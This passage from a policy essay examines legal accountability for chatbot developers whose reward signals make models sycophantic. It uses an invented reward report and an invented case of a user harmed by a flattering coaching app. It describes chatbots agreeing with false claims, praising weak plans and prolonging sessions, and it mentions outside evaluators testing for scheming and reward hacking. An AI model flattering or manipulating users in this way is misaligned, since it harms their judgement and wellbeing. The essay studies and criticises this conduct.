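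KGI has since produced a set of legislative components for lawmakers, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Modular Legislative Components to Help Spur Algorithmic Feeds that Put People First*. The components cover algorithmic feeds, and there seems to be no equally specific proposal to make chatbot developers disclose their reward weights.

### A specimen report

Suppose a company runs Tandem, an invented chatbot with five million weekly users. Version 3.4 adds a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The company's report might begin with the rewards:

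| Reward signal | Weight in 3.3 | Weight in 3.4 | Spread of scores | Share of influence in 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 36% |
| Helpfulness, judged by paid raters | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 27% |
| Safety | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Predicted thumbs-up | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 27% |

The spread, $s$, is how much a signal's scores typically vary between replies to the same prompt. If every reply gets the same safety score, safety can't affect which reply wins, however heavily the company weights it. A rough measure of each signal's influence is therefore:

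$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i s_i}{\sum_j w_j s_j}$$

Users' ratings have a tenth of the weight but more than a quarter of the influence, which is about as much influence as the paid raters have. A report that gave only the weights would be misleading. The measure of influence is itself approximate, because it doesn't account for signals that rise and fall together.

The rest of the report could be quite short:

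| Entry | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make casual conversation less stiff, with no loss of accuracy |
| Known side effects | Agrees with users' false claims on 9% of test prompts, up from 6% in version 3.3; opens 19% of replies with praise, up from 11% |
| Other settings tried | With a thumbs-up weight of 0.05, it agrees with 7% of false claims; with 0.20, it agrees with 15% |
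| Tests | 2,000 prompts containing false claims; a two-week live test on 50,000 users; staff review of 400 conversations with distressed users |
| Not tested | Conversations of more than 50 turns |
| Objections | Two of seven testers found the model too eager to agree |
| Monitored but not rewarded | Session length, daily return and complaints |
| Approval | The head of product, by name, with a written answer to the two testers |
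| Rollback | Restore version 3.3 within 24 hours if a daily sample of 2,000 prompts shows agreement with more than 12% of false claims; the engineer on duty can do this without permission |
| Next review | After 30 days, then every three months, and before any change to the weights |

With 2,000 test prompts, the 9% figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the increase from 6% is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 prompts, the margin would be nearly six points, and chance could trigger the rollback rule or hide a real problem.

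A court would probably find the side effects and the other settings most useful. They show that the company knew the update made Tandem more agreeable and that a lower weight was feasible. Lawyers can use the approver's name to identify whom to question.

The tests and the rollback rule would be more useful to a regulator, which could repeat the tests and check whether the company had followed its rule. The regulator could also ask why nobody had tested long conversations, in which OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken.

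Most users would have no use for the weights, but someone about to ask Tandem for advice on a business plan would benefit from knowing that the new version praises people more and corrects them less. So would a company planning to build a counselling app on it.

### Objections to publishing all this

The weights in a training objective are hard to interpret without the data. Mohsen Foroughifar, of Carnegie Mellon University, told Engadget that a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever else goes into it. Similarly, a thumbs-up weight of 0.10 would have different effects on a chatbot whose users mostly write code and on one whose users mostly want company. This is a good reason to publish test results alongside the weights and to let regulators inspect the data in confidence. The weights are still worth publishing, because a change in them identifies a decision that somebody made.

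Regulators may also be able to check a company's account of its rewards. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that uses a model's behaviour to describe, in ordinary language, the objectives that best explain an opaque reward. In tests with known objectives and with popular open reward models, it consistently recovered more than 90% of the reward behaviour. It requires a lot of computation and relies on language models as judges, which may be biased. A regulator would probably need the company's cooperation to use it on a private reward.

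Disclosure also invites gaming, which is a real problem for feeds, as X's experience shows. Users were posting theories about how to go viral soon after the January release, although Thickstun said they couldn't possibly draw such conclusions from it. After the August release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on advice about working within the system. X has responded by changing the rules. According to Mick, it now labels posts that fish for replies, and X states in its published description that predicted replies to those posts don't count. Chatbots are less exposed to gaming, but an organised group could flood one with ratings. A developer could publish the weight it gives to ratings but keep its methods for detecting fake ones secret.

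The hardest objection is that companies may be less candid if their entries can be used against them in court. The entry showing that Tandem agrees with 9% of false claims, up from 6%, might be an injured user's best evidence, and a company lawyer would be tempted to replace it with a sentence about minor changes in tone. Numerical entries make such vagueness easier to spot, and a company that tested carefully could use the report in its own defence. Leaving out the figure might not protect the company anyway, because a plaintiff can argue that it should have known, and its internal messages may come out in court.

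A company could still avoid a bad result by not running the test, so someone outside the company should decide which tests are compulsory. Aviation offers a partial model for encouraging honesty. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. Legislators could go further and keep reward reports out of lawsuits altogether, but injured people would then lose the evidence they find hardest to get.

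Finally, people may not read the reports. Critics have long worried that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people whom the models affect. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models, so some developers seem to read them. A few determined readers can also make a document useful to many others. Amnesty International (2025), for example, analysed X's public code while investigating how false claims about an attacker's identity spread before racist riots in Britain in 2024. Some entries are useful even if no outsider reads them. If Tandem starts agreeing with more than 12% of false claims, the engineer on duty has to restore the old version.

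## What developers should answer for

A reward report can record what a company chose, but it doesn't establish who owes money to someone the system hurts. Legislators and courts have at least six ways to hold a developer accountable, which are easier to compare when all are applied to one case.

### One user and two companies

Norwell and Kindling are invented companies. Norwell trains a chatbot model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Kindling, a coaching app with 200,000 users, pays to use the model and trains it further to make sessions longer. Kindling also stores what people tell it, so each conversation builds on earlier ones.

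Lena, a bookkeeper, asks Kindling whether she should leave her job to sell a folding bicycle trailer she has designed. The plan is weak, but the app calls it brilliant and brings up her "gift" in almost every session for the next six weeks. By then she has stopped sleeping, resigned and spent $60,000 of savings on prototypes. Hospital treatment for mania costs another $40,000. Neither company had tested its version of the model for sycophancy.

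### What disclosure would have done for her

Gilbert and colleagues' reward reports are the most developed proposal for disclosure, although they didn't offer them as a substitute for liability. The best argument for relying on disclosure alone is that customers and critics can react before anyone is hurt, and no judge has to decide how warm a chatbot should be. With such a report, Kindling would have learned that Norwell rewarded approval, and might have reconsidered adding a reward for long sessions.

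Both companies would have had to explain themselves in writing, but nobody could have made them answer a follow-up question, and nobody would have had to pay Lena. Disclosures can also be vague. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero on how well it explained where it got the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models, although OpenAI had mentioned that some of the data came from its users.

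### Judging the companies by their conduct

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that an AI program's lack of intentions should make no difference to accountability. Their argument would apply if Norwell claimed that its model never meant Lena any harm. They compare an AI program to an agent, such as an employee, who acts for someone else, except that the program has no intentions.

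Some legal rules depend on what a person knew or meant. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in an online threats case must show that the defendant understood the fear he was causing, because a stricter rule might deter other people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program doesn't need this protection because it won't hold back speech out of fear of liability. They would ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed it took reasonable care. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program. If a human coach would be liable for praising bad plans to keep clients talking, Kindling should be too.

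This argument is a little hasty, because Norwell could still fear lawsuits. A developer that might be sued over any encouraging reply could make its model guarded with everyone. Ayres and Balkin think a standard of reasonable care is flexible enough to avoid this. It is more likely to work that way if courts judge how a company tested its model rather than individual replies.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) goes further and proposes treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes, based on a set of factors. That could help Lena with a claim that requires intent, such as fraud, but she wouldn't need to prove intent for negligence.

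Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright, not flattery, but the duties they list apply well to it too. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test thoroughly, keep updating the system and warn users of increased risks. A warning would not excuse careless design. Since sycophancy was a known risk by 2023, Norwell should have tested for it. Kindling should have tested its own version in long conversations with memory switched on. If those tests would have prevented the harm, both companies would have to pay Lena and explain in court why they didn't run them.

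By the Hand formula, $B < P \times L$, whether a company must test depends partly on how many users it has. All the figures here are invented. Suppose one in four models tuned for session length is dangerously flattering, and a pre-launch test catches 60% of those. A dangerous model seriously injures one user in 50,000, at an average cost of $300,000. For an app with $N$ users, the test prevents an expected loss, in dollars, of:

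$$P \times L = 0.25 \times 0.6 \times \frac{N}{50{,}000} \times 300{,}000 = 0.90N$$

The test costs $30,000. It also leads the company to retrain the model 15% of the time, at $200,000 per retraining, which adds an average of $30,000. The total burden, $B$, is therefore $60,000. With 200,000 users, Kindling would prevent an expected loss of $180,000 by testing, so skipping the test is negligent. An app with 20,000 users would prevent an expected loss of only $18,000 and could lawfully skip the test, although each of its users is in as much danger as Lena. The duty to test begins at about 67,000 users.

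### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, the smaller app would still have to compensate anyone injured by its defective model. The law professor David Vladeck argued for this rule in his 2014 paper on driverless cars, *Machines Without Principals*. He reasoned that if a car crashes and nobody can explain why, the injured person shouldn't bear a cost that the makers could spread across all their customers. Lena is in a similar position, because she can't inspect the training that produced the flattery.

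Strict liability wouldn't necessarily lead to more testing. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that if courts judge reasonable care correctly, companies have the same reason to take care under negligence as under strict liability. The smaller app's developer still wouldn't spend $60,000 to avoid $18,000 of damages. But strict liability makes a company pay for injuries that occur despite proper testing, which it could ignore under negligence. The company therefore has a reason to reconsider decisions that courts rarely examine, such as whether to reward session length at all.

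Under this rule, Lena would still have to prove that the app caused her mania, which is much harder than proving that a car hit someone. She might also recover only the hospital bill, because product liability usually excludes purely financial losses, as the new EU directive does. And since fault wouldn't matter, Norwell might pay without explaining why it had rewarded approval.

A US Senate bill introduced in December 2023, which Ayres and Balkin cite, offers a compromise. It would have made companies strictly liable when their AI broke securities law, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Under a similar rule for chatbots, the companies, which have the records, would have to show that they took such steps, so Lena would not have to prove that they were careless.

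### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients loyalty as well as care. Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that collect people's data, and he calls these companies information fiduciaries. Khan and Pozen (2019) write in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that he had in mind companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter. The idea fits Kindling at least as well, because Lena told it about her hopes and it used what she said to keep her talking.

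A duty of loyalty applies to the training objective itself. Kindling would have to explain how longer sessions served Lena's interests, which would be difficult. Courts can make a disloyal fiduciary give up the profit from its breach, even if the client lost nothing. Knowing this, Kindling might have dropped the reward before launch. Norwell never dealt with Lena and would probably owe her no loyalty, so she would collect only from Kindling.

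Khan and Pozen argue that the proposal would solve at most a small fraction of the problems with online platforms, and that even this would undermine either directors' duties to shareholders or fiduciary law itself. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) defends the proposal against their criticisms. The objection about shareholders seems the weaker one, since investment firms already owe loyalty to their clients while making money for their owners, and directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable.

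Khan and Pozen also fear that talk of loyalty makes people complacent about companies whose business depends on surveillance, and this worry is harder to answer. If Kindling earns more the longer Lena stays, it can't easily be loyal to her. Judges might then weaken the duty until it forbade only the worst betrayals. An app with a flat monthly fee has less of a conflict, so the duty suits paid coaching or therapy apps better than free feeds. Ayres and Balkin similarly reserve the highest standard of care for AI that does a fiduciary's work.

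### Auditors inside the companies

Lena's case would have gone differently if somebody outside Norwell had examined the model before launch. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need access early because checking a finished model just before release is too late. Some dangers appear while the company is still using the model internally, and others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. An auditor with Norwell's training records could have spotted the reward for approval, asked for a sycophancy test, and looked again after launch. Norwell would have had to explain itself before anyone was hurt, though an audit alone would not compensate Lena.

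AI companies began to try this in late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that outside evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

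When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, mainly to avoid helping other developers. A company could give the same reason for removing reward weights from an audit.

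In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments:

| Group | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, including whether training encourages it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and OpenAI's monitoring |
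| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

These assignments only partly cover training objectives. Apollo will publish a report on training incentives, but it will focus on whether training teaches a model to undermine OpenAI's control. A model that flatters users because their ratings reward flattery isn't undermining that control, since it is doing what it was trained to do. METR could find flattery in the reinforcement learning run if it decides to look.

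Transluce's work is the most relevant to this problem because flattery can be a way of manipulating people, but it will assess the tests, not the rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of these models was too flattering, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

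Outside evaluators had also focused on other dangers before this. When OpenAI described the external tests of GPT-5, it listed autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory work and hacking, but not sycophancy.

Critics also question how much the evaluators will be allowed to see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read the company's Slack messages. Access to those messages would matter in a case like the April 2025 update, because OpenAI's staff reportedly discussed its sycophancy on Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

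Gyges's more basic objection is that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Meta's court-ordered auditor, by contrast, can take its concerns to a committee of attorneys general.

Six companies have also promised the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The listed commitments cover safety teams, controls and board reviews, but don't mention training objectives. They also apply to large companies, so a deployer such as Kindling could keep rewarding session length without any auditor noticing.

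### Dividing the bill

Ayres and Balkin point out that one company may build a model, another may fine-tune it, and a third may offer it to the public. They would give each a duty that depends on its role. Suppose experts in Lena's case train four versions of the model and measure how often each praises a weak business plan:

| | Without Kindling's tuning | With Kindling's tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without Norwell's reward for ratings | 5% | 17% |
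| With Norwell's reward for ratings | 15% | 41% |

Kindling's tuning multiplies the odds of flattery by about four in both rows, but it raises the probability of flattery by 12 percentage points for the first model and 26 for the second. If one flattering reply had caused all the harm, removing Norwell's reward would have prevented the harm nearly 60% of the time, and removing Kindling's tuning would have prevented it slightly more often. Lena could therefore show that each company probably caused the harm.

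The two percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be used to divide the damages. A fairer method is to average what each company adds when its change comes first and when it comes second. Norwell's reward adds 10 or 24 points, an average of 17, and Kindling's tuning adds 12 or 26, an average of 19. If Lena could recover her whole $100,000, Norwell would pay about $47,000 and Kindling about $53,000. A real court would also consider how careless each company had been.

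Kindling might argue that Lena should bear some of the cost. Ayres and Balkin expect people to check a chatbot's claims before publishing accusations about someone else. It would be harsh to expect the same of Lena, because the app was helping to undermine her judgement. A court might still reduce her award for money she spent before she became ill.

Some states let an injured person collect full damages from either company, which would protect Lena if Kindling went bankrupt. That rule would also have given Norwell good reason to make its customers test any version they tuned. In court, each company would have reason to introduce the other's training records, which Lena might not have known to ask for.

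### Open weights and an unfamiliar trait

Suppose instead that Norwell releases an open-weights model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it work. Kindling tunes a copy that Norwell never sees and can't withdraw.

In another version of the case, Kindling's tuning produces a trait nobody has seen before. The app learns to tell people that their best ideas come after midnight, because users who chat at night stay longer. Lena starts staying up until four, and the lack of sleep brings on her mania.

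| Rule | Who pays Lena if the weights are open | Who pays Lena if the trait is new |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | Nobody | Nobody |
| Negligence | Kindling, and Norwell if it released the model without testing or warnings | Kindling, if it missed something a reasonable check would have found or ignored complaints |
| Strict liability | Kindling, and Norwell if the downloaded model was already defective | Kindling |
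| Duty of loyalty | Kindling | Kindling |
| Outside audit | Nobody | Nobody |
| Shared liability | Both, with a larger share for Kindling | Mostly Kindling |

With open weights, Norwell loses the logs and the ability to roll the model back, so it would be unfair to hold it liable for whatever strangers do to their copies. It should still answer for the model as it released it, including the 15% flattery rate that Kindling started from. Disclosure becomes more useful because a reward report can be included with the download, and outsiders can test the model without asking permission. But if the person who tuned the model is an anonymous hobbyist, Lena may never find anyone to sue.

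*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers shouldn't escape liability for negligence just because the harm came about in a new or obscure way. That is persuasive for Kindling, because a company that rewards long sessions should expect its app to keep some people up too late, whatever it learns to say to them. It is less persuasive for Norwell, since nothing about thumbs-up ratings suggested that midnight would matter.

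A duty of loyalty and strict liability handle the new trait better than negligence does, because neither depends on anyone having predicted it. An auditor probably wouldn't have tested for the trait before launch, but might have noticed afterwards that sessions were getting later.

### What these rules would cost

Developers can reasonably object that strict rules would make them give up useful feedback. Users' reactions helped Cursor's model write code that programmers kept, and some people have found comfort in a warm chatbot. In the Hand example, Kindling's test prevents $120,000 more in expected harm than it costs and leads to retraining 15% of the time, so it would still be worth running unless each retraining cost users more than $800,000 in lost benefits, or $4 per person. Unlike a ban on training on users' reactions, a duty to test also lets a company keep any feedback that passes.

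Smaller companies have a stronger complaint, because companies like Kindling can't hire six evaluators as a large developer can. Norwell could help by giving its customers a ready-made sycophancy test. If that cut the cost of testing from $30,000 to $3,000, the duty to test would begin at about 37,000 users instead of 67,000 and protect more people. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest a safe harbour, which would protect companies that take a set of reasonable steps. Small deployers would welcome one for sycophancy, but somebody would have to keep the steps up to date, since chatbots that harmed a few users in Williams and colleagues' simulation still did well on standard tests.

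Companies may also replace their users' choices with their own values. This risk is greatest under a duty of loyalty, because a company must decide what people's interests are before it can serve them. The risk is smaller under negligence law, which concerns only injuries. Testing whether a model agrees with false statements requires few judgements about how anyone should live, though testing whether it praises weak business plans requires more. Lena may have wanted encouragement, and Kindling could have let her choose it. But she never asked for longer sessions, and Kindling had already put its own interests first when it trained the model to prolong them.
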